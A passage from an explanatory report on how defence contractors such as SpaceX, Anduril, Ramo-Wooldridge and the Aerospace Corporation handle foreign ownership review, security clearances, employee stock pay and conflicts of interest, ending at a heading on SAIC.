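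Access to information is a bigger concern. An investor with 0.1 percent who tours the factory may learn more than one with 4 percent who sees only a quarterly valuation. When pitching the investment to Leo, Kahlon promised updates on SpaceX's business, visits to the company and interviews with Johnsen. This does not necessarily contradict Stonerock, since SpaceX cancelled Leo's investment and Kahlon may never have kept the promise. Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a professor who has screened foreign investments for the State Department, told ProPublica that details of contracts or suppliers could help Chinese intelligence.

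Officials also consider whether the shareholder's country has a record of spying on the United States and whether a foreign government owns any part of the shareholder. So a Canadian pension fund and a Chinese state fund could buy identical stakes and face very different conditions.

Finally, the company agrees on a remedy with DCSA, which oversees defence contractors' clearances. The table shows how the standard remedies might apply when a foreign fund invests in a cleared start-up.

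| The fund's position | Usual remedy | Effect on the fund |
|---|---|---|
| 6% of the stock and no power to elect a director | Board resolution | It keeps its votes but gets no classified information |
| 20% and a board seat | Security control agreement | Its director stays, and a cleared outside director joins the board |
| 60% and effective control | Special security agreement | It keeps only a minority voice on the board |
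| 60%, where officials will not accept even a minority voice | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared US citizens vote its shares, though it keeps a say over a few major decisions, such as selling the company |

In every case the fund can keep its shares and any profit on them. The remedies restrict only its access and control, so a cleared company's staff can often sell to a foreign buyer, though a buyer that has to give up its votes will probably pay less.

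### What layered funds hide

Suppose five investors from Shanghai each want 1.2 percent of a cleared start-up. If they buy directly, the start-up reports their combined 6 percent on Form 328. But suppose each forms an offshore company that invests through a different Delaware fund with an American manager. The start-up's records then show five American funds with 1.2 percent each. Indirect foreign ownership still counts, but the start-up can report it only if the fund managers reveal who their investors are.

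A Cayman Islands company is itself a foreign interest, so Chinese money invested through one still counts as foreign. But the holding may appear to come from the Cayman Islands rather than China, which makes it harder for officials to assess the spying risk.

An American shell company can hide even more about the source of an investment. HAL9001 Partners Fund I, a Delaware shell company, put roughly $10 million into a SpaceX fund in 2020. ProPublica asked the investor who had signed the company's incorporation papers where the money came from and got no answer.

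Layers of funds can also reduce some of the risk. A fund's manager normally votes the fund's shares and deals with the company, so an indirect investor has less power than a direct one. A company could keep this advantage and remove the secrecy by requiring managers to name their investors and giving the names to DCSA.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, can separately investigate foreign investments and have them blocked or reversed. It usually has no authority over small, purely passive stakes, though specialists told ProPublica that officials regularly ask companies to add up their Chinese ownership.

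### Extending the review to unclassified contracts

Congress decided in Section 847 of the defence act for 2020 that companies doing unclassified work should also disclose their foreign owners. The rule the Pentagon proposed in May 2026 would apply this requirement to contracts and subcontracts above $5 million.

Before winning such a contract, a company would have to file Form 328, with contact details for each foreign beneficial owner, and get "eligible" status in DCSA's database. If officials found a risk that could be reduced, the company would have to agree to a remedy when the contract was awarded and carry it out within 90 days. If its ownership later changed in a way that might put it under FOCI, it would have three business days to report the new owner.

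Commercial products and services are exempt unless a senior official, whom the Pentagon has not yet named, decides that a contract poses a security risk. An AI company selling the Pentagon its ordinary model would therefore usually be exempt from the new rule. SpaceX already undergoes FOCI review because of its facility clearance, but many of its suppliers might face review for the first time.

The rule may still miss investors like those on the Tomales Bay list. Section 847 borrows its definition of a beneficial owner from securities law, which covers people who can vote shares or decide when to sell them. A passive investor in a fund normally can do neither. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Grassley proposed a different definition in June, but the Senate Armed Services Committee left it out of its defence bill, according to Covington's *Congress Considers Further FOCI Reforms as DoW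 Moves to Expand Disclosure Requirements* (2026). The committee did adopt their proposal to lower the threshold to $500,000. Its bill would also make one Pentagon office responsible for detecting hidden money from hostile countries.

DCSA's caseload would rise from roughly 2,000 reviews a year to about 41,000, according to Mondaq's *Got It Covered* (2026). PSC, an association of government contractors, supports risk-based protection but warns that the rule could delay purchases and make it harder for subcontractors to take part.

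The public comment period closed on 6 July 2026, and the rule was still a proposal later that month. In *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026), Covington had expected a final version by the end of the year.

### Questions from Congress and the listing

After ProPublica's first report, House Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about SpaceX's "potential obfuscation". As of October 2025, it was unclear whether the Pentagon had done anything in response. Senators Warren and Andy Kim asked for an immediate review in a letter dated 5 February 2026 (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

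The senators gave Hegseth until 20 February to answer 11 questions. They asked how many SpaceX shares belonged to investors with ties to China, whether those investors could see nonpublic information, and whether the Pentagon had ever conducted a FOCI review of the company. They acknowledged that no public evidence showed whether any such investor had enough stock to influence SpaceX. A full reply would probably include ownership details that the government keeps confidential, so it might not settle the matter in public.

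When SpaceX listed in June, it kept Chinese and Hong Kong investors out of the offering because of "regulatory and compliance risks", as ProPublica noted, citing Bloomberg. The ban covered only that sale. Once trading began, a buyer in Hong Kong could buy Lena's shares through a broker without either knowing who the other was.

SpaceX can no longer screen each buyer, but securities law requires anyone who acquires more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares to disclose the holding. Smaller holdings can remain undisclosed, which is less dangerous at SpaceX than elsewhere because Musk's votes prevent anyone else from taking control and small public shareholders get no special access to the company. A company that stays private, like Anduril, can still restrict who receives its stock.

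### What is known about Musk's clearance

Musk held a Secret clearance in 2019, when the government reviewed it after he smoked marijuana on a podcast, according to a Bloomberg News report that PolitiFact cites. By December 2024 he had a Top Secret clearance but no access to "sensitive compartmented information", which covers intelligence sources and methods, or to special access programmes, which have even tighter controls. About 400 SpaceX employees had access to sensitive compartmented information, and fewer had access to special access programmes.

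Fox Business' *Why Elon Musk doesn't have access to all of SpaceX's top secret* attributes these details to unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Political Wire's *Why Elon Musk Doesn’t Have Top Security Clearance* (2024) quotes the Journal as reporting that SpaceX's lawyers had advised executives not to seek higher access for Musk, because he would have had to answer questions about drug use and contacts with foreign nationals. They worried that his answers might endanger the clearance he already had.

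The Journal's sources also said Musk could not see certain information about the Starshield satellite network or enter most of the SpaceX buildings where staff do classified work. He rarely learned about classified parts of his rockets' cargo, such as sensors, according to Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Isn't Allowed To Know About SpaceX's Spy Satellites*.

Musk gave a different impression in February 2025, when he said he had held a Top Secret clearance for years and had "clearances that themselves are classified" (Marcus, *Judge forces Trump administration to tell what security clearance Musk had*). By then he was also working for the Trump administration, so his access may have changed since the Journal's report.

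The New York Times sued DCSA for a list of Musk's security clearances. In October 2025 Judge Denise Cote ordered the agency to release it, finding that the public had an interest in whether SpaceX's leader was properly cleared (Justice Department, *N.Y. Times Co. v. U.S. Def. Counterintelligence & Sec. Agency*, 2025). In March 2026 she let the government black out two entries on national security grounds (Justice Department, *N.Y. Times Co. v. U.S. Defense Counterintelligence & Security Agency*, 2026). The redactions are consistent with Musk's statement but do not show which programmes he may see.

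### How a company excludes an owner

The board formally excludes a director or officer by passing a resolution that names them. The board must confirm that the person does not need and will not receive classified information, and that their position does not let them harm the company's classified work. A company can also exclude someone only from information above a certain level. For example, it might exclude a director with a Secret clearance from Top Secret work.

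Musk's reported situation probably did not require such a resolution. A Top Secret clearance makes a person eligible for the most sensitive programmes, but they still need separate approval for each one, based on what they need to know. If Musk lacks approval for a programme, its staff must keep him out of their meetings, computer networks and secure rooms, even though he runs the company.

If Musk lost his clearance altogether, SpaceX might have to insulate its classified work from him or obtain a waiver, according to Fox Business. The board would find it difficult to declare that he has no power to harm classified work, because he is chief executive and elects every director. A proxy agreement would solve this problem for a foreign owner, but there is no standard equivalent for an American one.

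### When the owner cannot see the work

Suppose Priya, a cleared manager, runs a secret satellite programme that SpaceX has agreed to complete for $500 million. She needs another $100 million because a classified sensor keeps overheating. She can tell Musk the cost and the new delivery date, but not what went wrong. Before the listing he owned about 42 percent of SpaceX. With that stake, he would effectively bear about $42 million of the overrun. He has to trust her judgement, replace her or refuse to pay. A cleared director could examine the problem and advise him without revealing the secret.

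SpaceX warns investors that it may launch its own payloads ahead of additional government contracts to reach its goal of running AI computers in orbit. Musk could also have to decide whether to delay a spy satellite without knowing why the government needs it so soon.

Shareholders can sell stock more easily if they don't know about the company's classified work. Such knowledge may stop a cleared engineer from selling, but without it, Musk can sell if he has no other inside information and his lock-up has ended.

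A foreign government could also try to influence SpaceX through Musk's other companies. Musk is a US citizen, so he is not himself a foreign interest. But Tesla builds about half its cars in China, and almost 40 percent of its sales in 2024 were to Chinese customers. In March 2025 President Trump said it would be wrong to show Musk plans for a possible war with China, because his businesses there might make him "susceptible".

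In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze the Brazilian assets of SpaceX's Starlink business over alleged violations by X, which Musk controlled but SpaceX did not yet own. China could likewise threaten Tesla to get something from SpaceX. Form 328 mainly covers SpaceX's own foreign owners, debts and revenue, so the US government's main protection against pressure through Musk's other companies is its review of his personnel clearance. Keeping him out of secret programmes limits what he could reveal, but he would still control their budgets.

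That review depends partly on SpaceX's own staff reporting what they know. People told the New York Times that employees responsible for disclosure had let Musk ignore many reporting procedures for years because they feared losing their jobs (article reproduced in Tiger Brokers' *Elon Musk and SpaceX Face Federal Reviews After Violations of Security Reporting*). By December 2024 the government had opened at least three reviews of Musk and SpaceX. A security officer who is fired for reporting the chief executive could lose unvested stock as well as the job.

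SpaceX could reduce that pressure by letting a committee of cleared outside directors decide the security officer's pay and dismissal. Musk would still elect those directors, so the committee would be more independent if DCSA had to approve its members, as it does for the outside directors of foreign-controlled contractors. The same protection would help if researchers at xAI, now part of SpaceX, took on classified work, since they too hold stock in a company Musk controls.

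## Anduril's stock pay as a private company

Anduril makes drones, missiles, surveillance towers and the software that connects them, and it sells mostly to the US government and its allies. The value of its employees' stock therefore depends mainly on what the Pentagon decides to buy. Palantir and SpaceX shares depend less on government purchases because both companies also have large commercial businesses.

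Palmer Luckey, who had founded the virtual-reality company Oculus, started Anduril with several partners in 2017. *Anduril Pre-IPO Shares*, a guide for wealthy investors, reports that the company had roughly 7,900 employees by mid-2026 (Nichols, 2026). Anduril is still private, so it controls when employees can sell their shares.

### Developing weapons before anyone orders them

A traditional contractor often waits for the Pentagon to specify a weapon and pay for its development under a cost-reimbursement contract. Anduril decides for itself what to build and pays its engineers with investors' money. According to the business directory Komo, it offers governments a finished or nearly finished product at a fixed price. If nobody buys the product, investors lose what they spent on it.

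Most of Anduril's stock pay stays away from government auditors because the company develops products at its own expense and sells them at a fixed price. While it develops a drone, it doesn't bill any agency for the engineers' stock, so auditors have nothing to disallow. When it sells the finished drone, the fixed price keeps stock pay outside the cost rules, as it does at Palantir.

Anduril also builds factories before the revenue from them arrives. Its Arsenal-1 plant in Ohio cost $900 million, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In October 2026 it announced plans to invest $3.7 billion, more than its 2025 revenue, in a Maryland plant that will make submarine parts. The Navy awarded it a related contract worth up to $2.9 billion but tied the payments to production (Ramesh, 2026, *Anduril sets $90 billion valuation in employee share sale*). If production is late, Anduril's shareholders, including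 its staff, will have to wait for the money.

Officials can still require certified cost data before agreeing to a large fixed-price contract, unless there is enough competition or the product counts as commercial, as Palantir's software does. Few private customers want an interceptor drone, but a weapon can also count as commercial if the company developed it entirely at private expense and sold it competitively, in substantial quantities, to several foreign governments. Foreign sales could help Anduril avoid giving officials this data.

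Anduril doesn't develop everything this way. The Air Force, for example, has paid it to develop and test an unmanned combat aircraft.

### Valuation and revenue

Anduril's valuation rose from $14 billion in August 2024 to $61 billion in May 2026, according to the research firm Sacra. Nichols puts its 2023 revenue at roughly $500 million. Revenue doubled to $1 billion in 2024, according to Fortune (2025), and reached $2.2 billion in 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Anduril hauls in $5B for Series H round* (2026).

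| Date | Valuation | Previous year's revenue | Ratio | Same year's revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $14 billion | $0.5 billion | 28 | $1 billion | 14 |
| June 2025 | $30.5 billion | $1 billion | 31 | $2.2 billion | 14 |
| May 2026 | $61 billion | $2.2 billion | 28 | Not yet known | – |
| October 2026 (employee sale) | $90 billion | $2.2 billion | 41 | Not yet known | – |

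In all three funding rounds, investors valued Anduril at about 30 times its previous year's revenue. The valuation more than quadrupled over those rounds because revenue did too. But by the October sale, the valuation had risen by almost half in five months. Even if revenue doubles again in 2026, the $90 billion valuation would be about 20 times that year's revenue, compared with 14 times in the first two rows of the table.

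Nichols estimates that older contractors such as Lockheed Martin and RTX trade at around twice their annual sales, and Palantir at 56 to 62 times. If investors valued Anduril like Lockheed, it would need $45 billion of annual revenue to be worth $90 billion. To reach that, its revenue would have to keep doubling every year for more than four years. The Next Web's *Anduril raises $5bn at $61bn valuation, doubling in eleven months* calls a Pentagon agreement from March 2026 by far the largest contract in the company's history. The agreement is worth at most $20 billion over ten years, or $2 billion a year on average.

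Employees gained less than the headline valuations suggest. Gracia Group's *Anduril*, a broker's listing, gives a share price of $40.88 at the $30.5 billion valuation, and Nichols gives $68.95 for the 2026 round. The valuation doubled, but the share price rose by only 69 percent. Together, the prices and valuations imply that the number of shares grew from about 746 million to 885 million. New shares for investors in the 2026 round account for roughly half of the increase. The rest could include awards to staff and shares used to buy other companies.

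### What a grant is worth

In its job advertisements, Anduril typically gives a base salary range and states that most full-time offers include stock, but it doesn't give the size of the grant or the vesting schedule. Unlike listed companies, Anduril doesn't have to report the annual cost of its stock pay, so outsiders can't calculate an average per employee as they can for Palantir.

The share prices still make it possible to compare people who joined at different times. Suppose four engineers each received RSUs worth $200,000, each on a different date in the table below. The August 2024 price is an estimate calculated from the number of shares at the next funding round. The last column assumes that orders disappoint, revenue levels off at $4 billion, and investors value the company at five times revenue, or $20 billion. With about 950 million shares, each would be worth roughly $21.

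| Grant date | Price at grant | Shares | Value at $94.80 (October 2026) | Value at $21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | About $20 | 10,000 | $948,000 | $210,000 |
| June 2025 | $40.88 | 4,892 | $464,000 | $103,000 |
| May 2026 | $68.95 | 2,901 | $275,000 | $61,000 |
| October 2026 | $94.80 | 2,110 | $200,000 | $44,000 |

In this case Anduril would have almost twice its 2025 revenue, and investors would still value it more generously than Lockheed. Yet the engineer who joined in October 2026 would lose 78 percent of the grant's value, and the one who joined in June 2025 would lose about half.

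A sale of the company could be worse for them. Investors in start-ups usually have the right to take their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If Anduril's investors have that right and the company sold for $20 billion, those from the last three rounds would take back their $9 billion rather than accept $21 a share. That would leave $11 billion, or just under $15 for each of the other shares. In a stock market listing, investors normally give up this protection and their shares convert into ordinary ones.

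A company that wins a programme may still receive fewer orders than it expected. In 2025 Anduril took over an Army headset project worth up to $22 billion from Microsoft, and another company could one day take over one of Anduril's projects. The sums in such announcements are also usually ceilings, which the government may never reach.

An engineer whose programme ends could lose their job just as the company's stock falls. Researchers would face the same risk at an AI company that gave up its private customers to work only on a classified project.

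### Selling shares when the company allows it

Shortly before President Trump took office in January 2025, Anduril was in talks to let existing investors buy more than $100 million of stock from employees at a $14 billion valuation. The Information's *Anduril Doubles Revenue and Plans $100 Million Employee Tender* reported that this matched the valuation in the previous summer's funding round, although the shares had since become much more expensive on private markets. Employees who wanted cash would probably have had to sell for less than outsiders were willing to pay.

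The next known tender offer, which ran from 13 October to 9 November 2026, was much larger. Anduril let current and former employees sell up to about $1.3 billion of shares at $94.80 each. Staff in 16 countries could take part, whereas earlier offers had covered only the United States, Britain and Australia (Dina, 2026, *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*). The cap works out at about $165,000 for each of the company's 7,900 employees, though former staff could sell too and many people may have kept their shares.

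Employees have few alternatives. Nichols, citing the share-trading platform Notice, writes that Anduril does not allow any direct transfers of its stock. But Nasdaq Private Market's *Anduril Stock* says that employees can sell with the company's approval, which the platform offers to arrange. Both accounts could be true if Anduril can approve sales but rarely or never does.

Outside buyers get around the restriction in two ways. Some buy part of a fund that already holds Anduril shares, such as a $750,000 stake that Gracia Group listed for sale in May 2026. Others use a forward contract, in which a shareholder promises to hand over shares, or their value, after an event such as a stock market listing. Signing one is risky for an employee, because it may break the company's rules, and if the price rises sharply before the listing, the buyer gets the whole gain.

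The prices on trading platforms are rough indications. Nichols reported about $98 a share in early June, close to the price Anduril's staff received in October. Nasdaq Private Market's estimate for 28 October was $119.85, which would mean that employees were selling about a fifth below the market price. But the same page showed a highest bid of $260.80 and a lowest offer of $188.50. In a working market, a bid that far above an offer would have led to an immediate trade, so the page is weak evidence of what a buyer would have paid.

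The law against insider trading also covers private sales, so Anduril's cleared staff face the same problem as Palantir's. Tender offers make it harder to solve. An engineer who learned in October that the Pentagon was about to cancel a large secret programme shouldn't have sold in that month's offer, and the next one might be a year or more away. A pre-set trading plan would be hard to use because employees don't know the date or price of the next offer.

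### Warnings about unauthorised sellers

The restriction on transfers helps Anduril keep track of any foreign owners, as a cleared company must. It has also left many investors wanting shares they cannot buy, and fraudsters have targeted some of them. Anduril warned in a memo on its website that any offer not coming "from or through Anduril is very likely a scam", Jeans reported for Reuters in December 2025.

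He was reporting on the arrest of Giovanni Pennetta, a New York fund manager. Starting in February 2021, Pennetta persuaded at least six investors to put more than $10.5 million into a fund that he said owned Anduril shares or could get them. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2026), neither he nor his companies ever had any shares. He sent one investor a fake agreement with Anduril and two others a doctored bank statement that appeared to show their money going to an Anduril employee. The story was plausible because employees own shares and often want cash. Pennetta pleaded guilty to wire fraud in March 2026 and was sentenced to four years in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

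Buyers can also overpay when the seller does have a stake. In a separate case, the SEC alleged that a group of funds resold stakes in private companies to investors at undisclosed or inflated prices. The markups on Anduril were 29 to 57 percent over the seller's cost, according to Fortune (2026). The markups went to the middlemen, not to Anduril's employees, and the SEC did not accuse Anduril of wrongdoing.

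### Plans for a listing

Anduril has not set a date for a stock market listing. The Information thought one possible as soon as 2026, but chief executive Brian Schimpf said in July 2026 that the company was in no hurry. In November its chief business officer, Matt Steckman, said it hoped to list within two years. Salley (2026) noted in *Anduril says Wall Street is next* that the company had not filed registration papers or named banks to manage the sale.

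Schimpf told CNBC in October that tender offers give employees cash without the distraction of a moving share price, and let the company concentrate on increasing production. His argument has some merit, since SpaceX's engineers saw their shares lose half their value within weeks of its listing. But Anduril's stock can also lose value between tender offers, and its employees would find out later, perhaps after turning down another job because they thought their shares were worth more.

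If Anduril listed its shares, it would have to publish its profits, its main risks and the cost of its stock pay. Employees could then better judge whether $94.80 was a good price, though they would probably have to wait for a lock-up to end before selling.

### Recruiting engineers

The main argument for Anduril's model is that it attracts engineers who would not join an older contractor. Schimpf told investors that the company nearly doubled its workforce in 2025, so it clearly has no general difficulty hiring. That growth doesn't prove that the new employees came for the stock, or that they would have turned down Lockheed Martin. Some may have wanted faster projects or liked the company's mission. Many of the next recruits will be factory workers, for whom wages may matter more than stock. The Ohio plant had just over 300 employees in October 2026, and the state's development agency expects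 it to have 4,008 by 2035.

The stock's rise in value is better evidence. An engineer who received $200,000 of Anduril shares in August 2024 had about $948,000 on paper two years later. Lockheed can offer shares too, and its employees can sell them on any trading day, but a company that size is very unlikely to grow nearly fivefold in value in two years. Engineers willing to take a risk therefore had a good reason to choose Anduril.

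That reason weakens as the valuation rises. Even if Anduril issued no more shares, it would have to be worth about $427 billion for someone who joined in October 2026 to make the same gain. Lockheed was worth $130 billion in July 2026 (Jeans and Wang, 2026, *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation*). Anduril could offer newer recruits bigger grants to make up for slower growth, but this would dilute other shareholders.

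### Pressure to win government programmes

Critics of the model can argue that a high valuation pushes a company to seek government money whether or not its weapon is the best choice, and Anduril's fundraising gives this some support. In July 2026 the company was discussing a deal at a valuation of about $100 billion in which investors would also commit to a second round within a year at a higher price. Two people told Jeans and Wang that the second valuation might depend on Anduril meeting financial targets. Anduril said it had made no decisions about future financing. If it accepted such targets, it could meet them mainly by winning or speeding up government orders, and every employee with stock would benefit.

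The company's leaders also have influence at the Pentagon. Luckey co-directs Project Meridian, a Pentagon initiative to develop and expand military capabilities, which Elon Musk has also joined. When CNBC asked Schimpf about Luckey's ties to the Trump administration after Anduril won the Navy contract for submarine parts, he said the company wins on merit. The timing alone doesn't show otherwise. Older contractors also lobby hard for programmes, and their executives own stock too, so Anduril's valuation may strengthen an incentive to lobby that already existed.

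### Margins that taxpayers cannot check

A second objection is that taxpayers may pay too much for products whose costs they can't audit. Komo estimates that Anduril keeps 40 to 45 percent of its revenue after the direct cost of making its products, compared with 8 to 10 percent on typical cost-reimbursement work. This is an outsider's guess, because Anduril has not published its margins. The comparison also exaggerates the difference, because Anduril pays for development and overheads out of its margin, whereas the government reimburses a traditional contractor for many of those costs before adding a fee.

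Anduril sold more than 500 of its Roadrunner-M interceptor drones, along with electronic-warfare equipment, for $250 million, according to The Next Web. If production cost $150 million, the margin would have been 40 percent. At that cost, under a cost-reimbursement contract with an 8 percent fee, the government would have paid $162 million for production. Reimbursing about $81 million of development and overheads, plus the fee on them, would have brought the total to about $250 million. Taxpayers would have paid about the same either way, but with Anduril's method they would have paid nothing if the drone had failed.

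The development work would already be finished by the time of a second identical order. If most of the $81 million had gone to development, a cost-reimbursement contract would cost only a little more than $162 million. At the original fixed price, the Pentagon would again pay $250 million. Some of the extra money would fairly reward investors for the risk they took, and some would cover products that never sold. Officials who can't see the costs would struggle to tell whether the rest was excessive.

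A competing bid would help officials more than an audit of the engineers' stock. Steckman has urged the Pentagon to split large weapons orders among several suppliers. This would suit Anduril, which wants work that now goes to its older rivals, but it would also let officials compare prices. It would work best for drones and other weapons that the Pentagon buys in large numbers. For a secret system that the Pentagon needs only a few of, a second production line might cost more than the competition saved.

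## Ramo-Wooldridge and SAIC

Anduril's engineers gain when the Pentagon buys Anduril's drones, but Pentagon officials decide whether to buy them. The Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation, founded in Los Angeles in 1953 and owned by private shareholders, helped the Air Force make that kind of decision and oversaw other companies' work on the first US intercontinental ballistic missiles. Rival contractors and Congress objected to this arrangement until the Air Force moved much of the work to a non-profit in 1960. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), founded in 1969, did classified work for decades while its staff owned most of the company, without a comparable dispute over its ownership.

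### The Air Force's missile adviser

Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge developed military electronics at Hughes Aircraft. They left in September 1953 and formed their own company five days later with money from Thompson Products, a maker of car and aircraft parts. Thompson Products controlled 49 percent of the common stock and the two founders 51 percent, according to *The Legacy of TRW and Space Park* (Hromas, 2008). Each founder reportedly invested only $6,750.

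Ramo told NASA (1999) in an oral history that he and Wooldridge had meant to sell commercial semiconductors and computers. In their first week, the Air Force called them in and told them that the Soviet Union was developing long-range missiles. In February 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann concluded that the existing missile programme, led by the aircraft maker Convair, needed a radical reorganisation. That September the Air Force made Ramo-Wooldridge responsible for the systems engineering and technical direction of the Atlas missile.

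Ramo-Wooldridge worked out how the engines, guidance and other parts had to fit together, set their specifications and supervised the companies that made them. The Air Force itself signed the contracts with those companies. An engine maker therefore took technical instructions from a company that was neither its customer nor its owner, and had to show that company its designs.

Ramo-Wooldridge grew from 18 people in 1953 to 3,269 in 1957, of whom 1,961 worked on missiles. The U.S. Air Force's *Report of the Secretary of the Air Force Management Study Committee* (1960) said the arrangement worked "extremely well" and credited it with getting the Thor and Atlas missiles into service quickly. The programme's shortcuts also contributed to cost overruns and a series of failed test flights.

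### The ban on missile hardware

The Air Force had seen the danger of a conflict of interest from the beginning. The August 1954 recommendation to appoint Ramo-Wooldridge kept the company ineligible to develop or produce "the missile or any of its components". The Air Force chose Ramo-Wooldridge partly because it had no missiles to sell and so could judge other companies' work objectively.

Both of Ramo-Wooldridge's founders believed the company could not grow without manufacturing, according to *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation*, an official history (Johnson 2002). Thompson Products, a co-owner, also wanted a way into new fields. The ban covered only the ballistic missile programmes that Ramo-Wooldridge directed, so the company pursued contracts for computers, semiconductors and aircraft parts outside them.

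After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the Air Force relaxed the ban and let Ramo-Wooldridge build hardware for testing General Electric's missile nose cones. The company's missile division, by then called Space Technology Laboratories (STL), then built a lunar probe and the Pioneer 1 spacecraft. The probe was lost when its launcher exploded in August 1958, and Pioneer 1 flew that October.

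Competitors complained that STL could see their technical data and might later use it against them. They also feared that STL's closeness to Air Force planners would give it an advantage in bidding. Aircraft companies also objected because they wanted the Air Force to put one of them in charge of each missile instead. Some kept information from Ramo-Wooldridge where they could, which made its supervision less useful to the Air Force.

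Ramo-Wooldridge's new product lines needed more cash than the company had. Thompson Products supplied the cash in return for stock that would have given it more than 80 percent of the company by 1966, and the two merged in October 1958 as Thompson Ramo Wooldridge (TRW). Each founder's original $6,750 had reportedly become stock worth around $3 million.

TRW made STL a separate subsidiary and kept its own directors and senior managers off STL's board. But TRW still owned STL, so a decision by STL that helped TRW's factories would benefit the same shareholders.

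Suppose Walter, an STL engineer, owned one in every 10,000 TRW shares in 1959. He wrote the requirements for a guidance computer in a way that favoured TRW's designs and later earned TRW $5 million. His shares gained about $500. If the Air Force had made him sell them, TRW would still have gained the $5 million and owned STL. The conflict of interest came mainly from TRW's business, and employees' stock added little.

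### Congress and the Aerospace Corporation

Representative Chet Holifield of California held hearings on the missile programmes in February and March 1959. Critics attacked STL's "intimate and privileged position" with the Air Force. Ramo replied that STL had to earn a reasonable return for its owner but had no factory.

*Organization and Management of Missile Programs* (1959), the report of Holifield's committee, accepted that STL was doing an important job that the Air Force could not do itself. It also agreed that STL's rate of profit was low. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’* (1961), the committee still wanted to replace STL's "aggressive profit-making drive" with a quieter dedication to science and public service. It said STL had to become a non-profit to keep working for the Air Force.

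The government considered three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Owners who profit | Parent company that sells hardware | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL stays under TRW | Yes | Yes | The Air Force replaced it in 1960 |
| TRW sells STL to public investors | Yes | No | The Air Force Secretary vetoed it |
| A non-profit takes over the advisory work | No | No | The Air Force adopted it |

Selling STL to the public would have resolved the conflict over TRW's hardware, if STL also stopped building its own. Air Force Secretary James Douglas still refused, because he thought private owners would remain a problem as long as they used STL to make a profit. Even an adviser that builds no hardware can profit by recommending larger programmes that need more advice, or by keeping work that industry could do.

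STL's growth gave that objection some support. Douglas appointed a committee under Clark Millikan, a professor at the California Institute of Technology. It found that STL had grown far beyond the original plan, but added that the Air Force had encouraged or at least tolerated the growth.

Millikan's committee cared more about independence from suppliers than about profit. It said a permanent adviser must be "basically non-competitive", and it defined competition to include experimental systems as well as production. Its background notes discussed both non-profit and for-profit successors to STL. They suggested that a negotiated fee might automatically limit a for-profit company's growth, whereas only the Air Force could restrain a non-profit. The committee was also willing to let a profit-making engineering company direct individual projects if it had no factory.

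The conflict over hardware was the stronger objection, because an adviser's staff can want a bigger budget whether or not the adviser has shareholders. A House Armed Services subcommittee later held four days of hearings on the non-profit's own finances and management, published as *The Aerospace Corporation* (1965).

The Air Force announced the Aerospace Corporation in June 1960. The corporation took over planning, early design, evaluating contractors' proposals and monitoring their work. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the missile programme, had feared losing STL's best people, and he insisted that STL keep its technical role on the existing missiles. Hromas writes that 1,700 of STL's 3,680 employees transferred. Gruntman's *TRW and The Aerospace Corporation* (2004) gives a similar figure for everyone Aerospace had hired by the end of 1960, so fewer may have come from STL.

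TRW's owners benefited from the separation. STL was free to bid for satellite contracts, and TRW became a major space contractor before Northrop Grumman bought it in 2002.

The federal government later drew on this experience in writing general purchasing rules on organisational conflicts of interest, which arise when a company's other business could bias its work for the government or give it an unfair advantage. A company that provides systems engineering and technical direction for a weapon, without overall responsibility for building it, normally may not supply that weapon or its major components. The rule does not require the company to be a non-profit or stop it from paying its staff in stock.

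### What Aerospace and similar organisations pay

The Aerospace Corporation is now a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC), as is the part of the RAND Corporation that studies strategy for the Air Force. FFRDCs have access to sensitive government information and competing contractors' private data. In return, they must avoid organisational conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with companies for federal contracts. Aerospace has no shareholders, so it has no stock to give its staff.

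Millikan's committee had considered how to replace it. In its notes, the committee advised that a non-profit should take account of STL's existing pay rates, which were set to attract good people, and credit employees' past service towards their pensions. It also suggested bonuses or deferred pay for executives, within the limits of tax law.

In 1961 the House Appropriations Committee called the use of non-profits largely "a subterfuge to avoid the restrictions of civil service salary scales" and recommended cutting Aerospace's budget from $35.2 million to $30.2 million. Air & Space Forces Magazine countered that non-profits competed with industry, not the government, for talented staff. Max Golden, the Air Force's general counsel, argued that it would be hard to hold non-profits to government pay scales unless all private contractors had to follow them too.

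Aerospace can still pay more than the civil service, whose main pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025. But several rules limit what it can offer:

- The government's cap on reimbursable pay, $671,000 for 2025, matters more to an FFRDC than to a company with private customers, because an FFRDC has little other income.
- Tax law requires a charitable non-profit to pay no more than is reasonable for the work. Senior insiders who receive too much owe a 25 percent tax on the excess and must pay the excess back.
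- The non-profit itself owes a 21 percent tax on annual pay above $1 million. Since 2026 this has applied to any employee, not only the highest paid.

If Aerospace paid an AI researcher $1.5 million a year, with a cap of $671,000, it would have to find the other $829,000 itself, plus $105,000 in tax. It could do this for one or two people but not for a whole laboratory.

Aerospace had revenue of $1.29 billion in 2023 and has more than 4,500 employees. Salaries, benefits, buildings and equipment must all come out of less than $290,000 per employee, so average pay must be well below that figure. Palantir's stock awards alone averaged about $154,000 per employee in 2025. Chief executives of the largest FFRDC operators earn more than $1 million, but a salary can't rise tenfold with a share price as stock can.

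FFRDCs instead offer a good salary, retirement benefits, fairly steady work and unusual access. An engineer at Aerospace can compare several contractors' satellites, while an engineer at a contractor mostly sees that company's own. This may appeal to someone who cares more about the problem than the money, but the choice is harder for someone who already has valuable unvested stock elsewhere.

Staff at a non-profit can still own shares in other companies. In 2006 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs FFRDCs, studied a multi-year purchase of F-22 fighters. Its president, the retired admiral Dennis Blair, was also a director of EDO, an F-22 subcontractor, and had a financial interest in EDO's stock. The Pentagon's inspector general found that Blair had broken the institute's conflict rules but had not influenced the study. He resigned from both organisations.

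### SAIC's internal stock market

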